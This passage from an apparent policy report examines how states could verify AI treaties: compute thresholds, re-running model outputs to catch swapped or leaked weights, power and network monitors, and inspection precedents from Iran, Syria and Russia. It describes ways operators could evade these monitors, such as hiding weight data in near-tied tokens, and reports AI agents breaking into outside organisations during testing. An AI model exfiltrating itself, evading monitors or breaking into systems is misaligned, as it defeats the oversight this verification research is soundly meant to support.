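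Companies have begun to build parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot by Amodo, an engineering firm, that combines network recording and re-running on one rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This outside testing is especially valuable because both companies have an interest in the field's success. Both projects still involve far fewer than 100,000 chips.

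The most ambitious idea is a mathematical proof that a training run obeyed the rules, which anyone could check without learning anything else about the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists such proofs among the tools that treaty proposals depend on but that "do not yet exist at governance grade". Chips that can run models but cannot train them are similarly uncertain. MIRI notes that the inference chips now on sale can train models, though poorly, and that a determined government might use them to do so.

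### Why three reports give different answers

Scher and Thiergart concluded that countries could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to start very soon. Harack and colleagues thought checking data-centre computing would first require five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States could start using these with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal employees. The other three use security features in chips, network recorders, and sensors such as power meters. These would give stronger evidence, but states could probably get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems.

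Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about access. Scher and Thiergart assume very strong political will, so they can, for example, let inspectors read code while recording the power-use patterns of permitted work. Harack and colleagues allow for military secrecy. They also assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, and that algorithms will improve quickly.

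States could probably enforce the 10²⁶ rule at large known data centres now if they let inspectors live on site and look at code, but if the code must stay secret, they have to wait for technology that can check compliance without revealing it. Harack and colleagues' assumption about small sites is stricter than this rule needs at present, because 2.9 million chip-days are hard to collect from small sites.

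The three reports are not independent, because Aaron Scher is an author of two of them and Miles Brundage is an author of a different two. All three rest mainly on published research and expert judgement, and none describes a trial in a large data centre. The 2026 experiments are therefore important. They mostly support the caution about sensors, because detectors worked very well when operators were honest but less well when they were dishonest.

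The estimated dates have also slipped. Scher and Thiergart's report, first published in November 2024, estimated that secure chips would take at least two years. Two years later, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant hardware needed to trust a chip's own readings did not yet exist. Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate depends on serious effort, and a few pilots and small research teams fall short of that.

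### Whether 10²⁶ FLOP is still the right number

A verifier could enforce the rule perfectly and still miss a dangerous model, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that developers need.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Using this scale, it estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year from now.

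| Time | Compute for the same capability | Chips to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 17,000 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,800 |

After about 15 months, the run would fit on a site with 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest that satellites reliably find. After two years, it would fit on a site that draws less than 3 MW, which many more companies and governments could afford.

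Other estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of the falling price of running open-weight models that estimated algorithmic progress at 3.2-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8. At 3.2-fold a year, the same fall would take three years instead of two. The same work reports that most of the measured gains between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that help more as training runs get larger.

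If many methods work much better at large scale, someone evading a cap with a small hidden run would not get the full sixfold benefit, and the table overstates the problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of such a method, which improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Davidson was asking whether AI could rapidly improve itself, and guessed that scale dependence had only a small effect on that. Companies could settle much of the uncertainty about scale dependence by publishing their own measurements.

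AI companies have started to publish some figures on their training compute. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including models that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the company as saying that many used "considerably less", and adds that the figures include the later stages of training. backslashN saw this as very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" would still allow Anthropic's most capable models to have used more.

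Nesov is right about the wording, but the disclosure still shows that under a 10²⁶ rule, Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models without declaring them. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company used. This suggests that outsiders cannot yet measure a single run from public evidence. McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

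### Lower thresholds, and other things to count

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported California's frontier AI law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

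David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller companies. He argues that it is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, and that the costs could give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October, he had written that a bill with the same threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

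The burden on companies depends on what the rule requires. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, which would cost $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A company that can pay for such a run can also afford to fill in a declaration, but it might not be able to afford resident inspectors and a second set of computers. A treaty could require declarations above 10²⁵ FLOP and inspections only for much larger runs.

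Lowering the threshold also makes verification harder. 10,000 chips can already complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten quote estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, compared with at most 1,325 above 10 MW. To keep up with sixfold progress a year, negotiators would have to cut the threshold by about 14% a month. They would do better to agree on a formula and a review date than to reopen the treaty each time. Eventually, though, there would be more possible sites than any inspectorate could cover. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because factories remain few and inspectors can keep watching the chips they already know about.

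A treaty could instead count chips. Two of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is 10,000 and 100,000 chips if each chip peaks at 10¹⁵. Inspectors could check such a rule with records and visits, without having to decide where one training run ends and the next begins. The rule would also apply to companies that only run models for customers. If it exempted them, inspectors would again have to tell inference from training. Better algorithms would also weaken the rule.

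Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its chip-hours, with the user, model and data involved. The company would sort the work into categories such as serving customers, safety research and making models more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut the share of its compute spent on making models more capable from 66% to 20%.

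This approach covers small experiments and reinforcement learning, which a limit on single runs can miss. It depends on deciding which research makes models more capable, and Dean and Larsen admit the line is hard to draw. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. An auditor could easily distinguish 66% from 20% with an error that size. But the method would still be useless for the original rule, because 6% of a company's million chips is 60,000 chips, enough for an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP every 48 days.

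Compute is still worth counting, but a single fixed threshold will not stay useful for long. Scher and Thiergart expected this, and warned that danger would increasingly come from later training stages and from how people run finished models. A treaty that relied on compute would also need evidence of what the models can do.

### Trials that would settle more

The most useful experiment would be a blind trial in a working data centre with at least several thousand chips. One team would run ordinary work and sometimes add an undeclared training run. A second team, using only the meters, network equipment and logs that a treaty might allow, would try to work out when these runs happened and how large they were. The teams would publish how many runs the second team missed, how many false alarms it raised, what the equipment cost, and whether any secrets leaked.

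In 1988, while still negotiating limits on underground tests, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at their test sites. Each side could see how accurate the instruments were and what information they revealed. American and Chinese engineers could hold a similar trial with one training run in each country. If they could reliably find a disguised run without seeing the code, Harack and colleagues' five years would look realistic. If a well-funded team kept evading detection, states would have to choose between resident inspectors and a rule they could not check.

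A second trial would test the search for missing chips. Governments and manufacturers would combine their production, sales and scrapping records for one model of chip and see how many chips they could not account for. If tens of thousands were still missing after a serious attempt, a hidden run would remain possible however well the meters worked.

A forum could take several steps without inspectors. It could persuade the three memory makers and the main chip designers to report their production in a common format. It could compare declared sites with satellite images and publish the differences. It could maintain a shared library of power recordings for researchers to test their detectors on. The library would build on the H200 measurements behind *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), some of which contain training hidden among declared customer work. The forum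 could also ask developers each year for the smallest training run that reached a fixed set of capabilities, and use the answers to revise the threshold.

The Global Dialogue, the OECD or the institute network could begin any of this under its existing powers. The blind trial would need a company willing to lend a data centre, and companies whose employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* would be the natural ones to ask.

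## Whether claims about model weights can be verified

A perfect count of training compute would still not show what a developer did with the finished weights. An agreement might require developers to test each model before using it, keep dangerous models inside guarded sites, and destroy any model that fails. A verifier would then have to check four claims:

- The weights that passed the test are the weights in use.
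- No unreported model is running at a declared site.
- The weights have not left a secure site.
- The developer has deleted a model.

An operator can support the first two claims with evidence from places it controls. For the last two, it would have to show that no copy exists anywhere else. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors could compare its stock of enriched uranium with the records of the plant that had made it. Inspectors cannot make a similar comparison for weights, because a file does not show how many times it has been copied.

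### Matching the tested model to the model in use

The operator starts by computing a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. One common type is 64 characters long, whatever the size of the file. Changing a single weight out of a trillion gives a completely different string. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, so the operator can safely give the hash to a rival government.

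Evaluators then test the model in a secure processor, which hides its contents even from the machine's owner. In Scher and Thiergart's approach, the processor runs only code that both sides have approved. It can also compute and sign the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded. If the processors that serve customers produce the same fingerprint, they have loaded the same file. MIRI notes that this could catch an operator substituting a weaker model during the test, which the institute network's joint exercises could not have detected. But the method depends on chip attestation, which a well-funded government might be able to fake. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that users must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and for Nvidia chips, China would have to trust an American company.

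A verifier can get separate evidence by re-running a sample of the model's outputs. For each answer, the operator logs the question, the answer and the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds random noise generated from the seed. It then picks the token i with the highest value of

ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score, gᵢ is the noise and T sets how much the noise counts. Anyone who has the same weights, question and seed should get the same token. The verifier picks logged answers at random and checks them against the declared weights. This is cheaper than writing the answers was, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put the usual gain in speed at three to ten times.

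If 1% of outputs come from an undeclared model, each random check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. This holds whether the operator has logged a million answers or a billion. If only 0.1% of outputs come from the undeclared model, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same result. Rare cheating is much harder to find. An operator who used a banned model for one answer in a million would have little to fear from 3,000 checks, and those few answers might be the ones its intelligence service wanted.

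### Why honest re-runs disagree

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a calculator keeps only three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. In an AI model, the order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the chip is handling at once. The differences are tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one the model picks. Everything the model writes afterwards may then be different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times, with the random noise switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

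The paper's own method checks each token given the tokens that actually came before it in the log, so one disagreement does not affect later checks. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the others, the method measures how far the logged token scored below the verifier's choice, and averages this over many tokens. With false alarms limited to 1%, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly that an operator had compressed the model's weights to four bits each. Some subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, the method could not reliably detect a small change in sampling temperature when the honest results came from two types of chip, but it could when the verifier used the same chips and software as the operator.

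A completely different model should be easier to spot than a compressed copy of the right one. However, the main experiments did not include a copy retrained to drop its safeguards, which is probably the swap inspectors would worry about most. Such a copy might answer most ordinary questions as the original would.

False alarms are a serious problem if cheating is rare. Suppose each check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. In 300 checks, an honest operator would trigger three alarms on average, and an operator who took 1% of its answers from another model would trigger about six. But an honest operator would also trigger six or more about one time in twelve, so six alarms would be poor grounds for accusing a government.

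It may be possible to remove the disagreement altogether. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results if the operator recorded five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it had divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together at each step. Only the last changes from moment to moment. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

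Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. It reproduced one part of a small model exactly on four types of chip, and in another part it matched all 71 million intermediate values. A verifier might therefore not need the operator's type of chip. With exact matching, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records, and a single mismatch shows that a record is wrong. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could do the work. The results cover Nvidia chips and finished models, not training.

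Operators also have commercial reasons to make their results repeatable. According to *LLM-42* (2026), users want this for tasks such as audits, and two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, recently adopted a method for achieving it.

### Looking for an unreported model

Re-running logged answers cannot reveal a model that the operator left out of the log. A model needs far less equipment to run than to train. One with 10¹² weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits in the memory of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which is 0.016% of the chips at a site with 100,000. In Kimpson and colleagues' best result, power accounting could still leave up to 5.9% of a site's capacity unexplained.

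Measuring individual chips gives finer detail. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a monitor that learns the electrical patterns of declared work and raises an alarm at anything else. It worked when it had learned every kind of declared work. When the researchers left one kind out, declared work could set off the alarm, and when they included training among the declared work, the monitor no longer detected hidden training. Even a correct alarm shows only that some work was undeclared, which could be an honest mistake. The test used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, so there is little evidence yet about how the monitor would perform at a large site.

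Network traffic may be better evidence, because a model that serves outsiders has to send its answers off site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a recorder that would give the verifier a hash of everything that left the site. The verifier could later ask which declared model had produced any part of that traffic. An unreported model could still escape detection if its results stayed inside or were very short. For example, the most valuable result from a model doing AI research might be a few lines of code.

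### Keeping weights inside a site

A verifier can limit how fast data leaves a site, which gives inspectors time to notice a leak of a large file. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so it would take 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days, to pass through a link that carries one megabit (10⁶ bits) a second. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compression shortens the transfer, so negotiators should not base the limit on the file's uncompressed size.

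An outbound limit of one megabit per second might suit a laboratory that holds an unreleased model, but a site that serves customers has to send out far more. Its operator could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers by slightly changing the wording. Re-running the answers limits this, because the operator can change a token without being detected only where ordinary rounding differences might also have changed it.

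Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this would cut the information an operator could hide to less than 0.5% of what unchecked answers could carry. At a site that sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. A bigger site would leak data faster. The network recorder's designers applied a similar rate, 0.1 bits per token, to 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second.

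| Way out | Speed | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| All answers from 200,000 chips, unchecked | 6.8 gigabits a second | 20 minutes |
| The same answers, with re-running | 40 megabits a second | 2.3 days |
| A link limited to one megabit a second | 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) tested how quickly a verifier could notice a leak of model weights. Honest re-runs of four models differed in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, so 41% to 87% of complete answers contained at least one difference. Because an alarm at every difference would be useless, the method adds up evidence across answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

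The method caught every leak by an attacker who did not know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew them could change only the tokens that were almost tied. At the highest leak rates in the test, the method always caught this attacker within 250 answers on two models, but almost never on the other two. An operator breaking a treaty would know the seeds, so the results for this attacker are more relevant. On one of the models where the method failed, the attacker leaked 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, the 200,000-chip site would need about a week to leak a terabyte, and leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens. Exact matching would help too, because the operator could no longer explain changed tokens as near-ties.

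These three studies of re-running share a co-author, Keri Warr of Anthropic, and tested models with at most 32 billion weights, so it would be useful for others to repeat them on larger models. They also deal mainly with faulty or hacked servers. Rinberg and colleagues, for example, assume that the logs are secure, that the attacker cannot predict which answers the verifier will check, and that no data leaves by another route. A company can meet these conditions when it is protecting itself from thieves. Under a treaty, the company or its government may be the one leaking, so the verifier itself would have to secure the logs, keep its choice of answers unpredictable and block other routes for the data.

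An employee could also walk out with a terabyte on a drive that fits in a pocket, so inspectors would need to search people as well as watch cables. They would have to start before the training run produced anything worth copying, because no later check could rule out an earlier copy. Scher and Thiergart thought that within one to five years developers could learn to keep weights in the data centre where they trained them, given very good security and probably continuous monitoring. They also described a more speculative idea, in which a monitored data centre would carry out one small but essential part of the model's calculations. A stolen copy of the rest would be useless unless the thief could reconstruct the missing part.

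### Deleting a model

A verifier can check that a single device has been erased. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) cites earlier research on "proofs of secure erasure". In the basic version, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's memory and then asks for it back. The device can return it all only if it has overwritten everything it held before. Inspectors could also destroy the drives, but neither method reveals a backup stored elsewhere.

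A successful check also holds only for the time when it is made. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) deals with a related problem, in which a company removes one person's data from a model's training set. A single proof is not enough, because the company might put the data back later. Similarly, a developer could delete a model during an inspection and restore it the following week. Inspectors could compare the fingerprint of every model that a site loads with a list of deleted models' fingerprints, but changing one weight would produce a new fingerprint, so they would also have to compare how the models behave. A developer that kept its code and data could also train the model again, and the verifier would again have to look for a forbidden training run.

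A claim that model weights have been deleted is believable only if the weights never left a monitored site. Otherwise, testimony from a former employee who knows about a backup may be more useful than any technical proof.

### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can verify where the copies are, who is running them, or whether anyone has deleted them. People with a copy can also retrain it and remove its safeguards without telling anyone.

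Scher and Thiergart think that governments probably could not control all the necessary hardware if a model ran on consumer computers. If the model needed more than 64 of the best AI chips, controls might be feasible but very difficult. Restricting data-centre chips could also help if the model ran much more slowly on consumer computers, although these restrictions would become less effective as hardware improved.

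Some claims become easier to verify once a model's weights are published. Anyone can compute the published file's fingerprint and see whether it matches that of the model evaluators tested. Anyone can also check whether a company that offers the model is really running it, as Karvonen and colleagues did in a small study of companies offering Llama 3.1 8B. An agreement could therefore require tests before publication, and governments could verify that the tests took place, but they could not recall the model if the tests missed something dangerous.

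### Checking weights without exposing them

Re-running outputs, like re-running training, requires the weights. Developers would have good reason to refuse such checks, because a spy among the inspectors could steal the weights and each computer used for checking would also need guarding.

One way to check claims about model weights is to use equipment that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, perhaps in a neutral country, that both sides have verified and that would report the results without revealing the weights. Someone would still have to build it, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists small trusted clusters among the field's open problems, along with a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design.

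The proposed network recorder does not need any single processor that both sides trust. Glass splitters divide the light in the cables, so the operator can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. Some fields in network messages must contain random numbers, and whoever chose them could use them to hide data. To prevent this, each side commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. The designers think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, but the design still needs testing on real equipment.

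Secure processors offer a cheaper way to verify these claims if both sides trust the manufacturer. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer repeats selected steps of a company's training or inference inside such a processor. The customer then compares the results with hashes the company recorded earlier, allowing for small rounding differences.

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust hardware, but they are still very slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a proof for one output of Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. An ordinary processor checked the proof in 46 seconds without access to the weights, but the output and its proof took about 13.9 hours to produce. The proof covered only 5 of the 163 parts of the calculation. If those five were chosen at random, the check would have had about a 3% chance of catching an operator who faked one part. Such proofs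 could be used for an occasional audit of an important test result, but not for the daily traffic of a large site.

### What a forum would need

To check that a tested model is the one in use, a forum would need a register of model fingerprints, a common format for logs, and an agreed limit on how far re-runs of the same model may differ. ISO and IEC or the ITU could write the technical rules under their existing procedures. The forum would also need trusted computers, engineers to run them, and authority to choose the samples itself, none of which any civilian AI forum has.

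Of these forums, the institute network has the skills closest to those needed to verify such claims, and its members could extend their joint tests without a treaty or any secret information. One institute would log answers from an open-weight model but secretly take 1% of them from a retrained copy. The other institutes, using different chips, would try to find the answers that came from the copy.

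To verify claims about leaks or deletion of model weights, a forum would need to have people and equipment at the site before training finished and keep them there for as long as the weights remained dangerous. Even the IAEA's inspectors do not have to stop anyone from copying the material they safeguard.

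## Whether states and companies would admit inspectors

Inspectors can stay at a site for years only if the host keeps letting them in, and governments have withdrawn that consent before. The IAEA and the OPCW, the nuclear and chemical inspectorates, have missed some breaches that better instruments might have helped them detect. In other cases, their inspectors reported a breach or said they had been denied entry, and governments did little or could not agree on what to do.

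### Iran

An exiled opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The response was stronger than the detection. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) credits the sanctions with starting the talks that led to a deal in 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and much closer inspection, and other governments lifted sanctions.

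The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although IAEA reports still showed Iran complying. Iran then gradually stopped keeping to the deal's limits. Other states offered benefits in return for inspections can see that a clean report does not guarantee those benefits.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach again, over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. In November, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the attacks. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

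Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. It contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors should check such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but they had not seen it for 17 months. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the war. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began.

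Iran says it will resume full cooperation when conditions permit, but not while the US president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring would reverse cause and effect, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited the IAEA's view that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. Iran's fear of attack is reasonable, but the Bushehr visits show that inspectors can work in the country. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

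Under the UN Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint from one party would bring back the old UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block their return with a veto. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China dispute their validity. Inspectors were still waiting for access more than a year later.

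In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who supports such an agency, points out that hardly anyone doubted the inspectors' main findings on Iran, and yet "bombs are still falling". He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can measure large-scale enrichment, but the United States and Israel disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres without learning that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed down research.

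AI would also leave less time to respond. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A site with 100,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 29 days, so it could have completed 18 between the first Israeli strikes and the Board's meeting in November 2026.

### Syria and Russia

Syria built a suspected nuclear reactor without the IAEA noticing, and Israel bombed it in 2007. Inspectors visited the ruins once, in 2008, and found uranium particles, but Syria refused to let them return. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and its Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

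Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) doubted that the declaration was complete, and from 2021 Syria refused a visa to the lead expert of the team checking it. In 2025, after President Assad's fall, the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites might be linked to the old weapons programme, far more than Assad's government had declared.

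They also established who was using the weapons. In 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed Syria's government for a sarin attack that April. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. OPCW members got around the veto in 2018 by voting to let the organisation's own staff identify attackers. In 2021, four years after the attack, they suspended Syria's voting rights. This was a light penalty, but Wasil notes that Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council.

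In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. By that November, when Wasil wrote, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation of Russia, and no member had asked for a challenge inspection. OPCW laboratories found riot-control gas, which the convention bans in war, in samples from a Ukrainian trench, but the OPCW did not say who had used it. Members had voted Russia off the Executive Council in 2023.

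Russia also stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended the treaty the following February. The United States cancelled Russian inspectors' visas in response. Wasil and colleagues explain that the treaty's commission could decide only by consensus, so it could not overrule either side. Both governments promised to keep to the warhead limits, but neither could still use inspections to check the other's compliance. The treaty expired in February 2026.

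A refusal to admit inspectors is at least easy to detect. An AI treaty could make refusal itself a breach, so that members could respond without proving what was happening inside the building. The treaty could also copy the reversed veto in the Iran deal, so that members would stop selling chips to a state that refused entry unless they voted to continue. Sales would have to stop sooner than the 30 days allowed in the Iran deal, because a forbidden training run might be over by then. This penalty would work on states that import chips, and it would need the cooperation of the few that make them.

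### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has wider rights over AI developers than any international forum has. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the cap discussed above.

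*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can examine a model. It can demand access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including everything the company's own employees can reach. It can make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. It can appoint outside experts, after checking their security and their ties to the developer over at least the previous year. If a model appears to break the law and could cause serious damage, the Commission can keep it off the market even before opening formal proceedings. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

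A verifier would want most of these powers, and could probably use them to check whether the model in use is the one that was tested. But they do not include surprise visits to data centres, which a verifier would need to search for unreported training.

The Commission has so far only asked for information. Its first formal requests, dated 24 August, covered security, safety and copyright (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations, both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 9 October it called a special meeting of its scientific panel about losing control of models.

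In November the Commission asked the two companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month or in January. More than four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had announced no fine or market ban over the break-ins.

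One reason for caution may be a legal dispute over whether the AI Act covers the break-ins, which happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the break-ins outside the Commission's authority. But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and it is unclear whether a laboratory test counts as that once the model escapes. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks.

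It is disputed whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company never releases. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may. The dispute matters more because an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's incident. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents might not be.

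The Commission's ability to help verify a cap would also depend on whether the Act covers internal models. Under a broad exemption like the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention, a training run would be over before the rules applied. A court ruling that the Act covers internal models would be one of the most useful developments for verification in Europe.

The Commission also has few people for this work. In June 2026 only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signers complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results.

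### American access

In the United States, government access to models before release is formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and expressly rules out a licence requirement. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for this access beyond deciding whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury and two security agencies lead the work. CAISI, the government's testing institute, has separate agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it is unclear how these relate to the order.

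Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like licensing. A company that has seen this happen may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test. But a treaty partner would find a right to examine a model much more useful than the US government's power to withdraw it, and that government might want to protect the company.

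Six companies have now agreed to more regular checks. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before the standards exist. The commitments carry out a voluntary September accord with President Trump. They show that companies can accept outside auditors when they expect refusal to bring something worse. Another government would still need to know who pays the auditors, whether they see training logs, and who receives their findings.

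### What would make states consent

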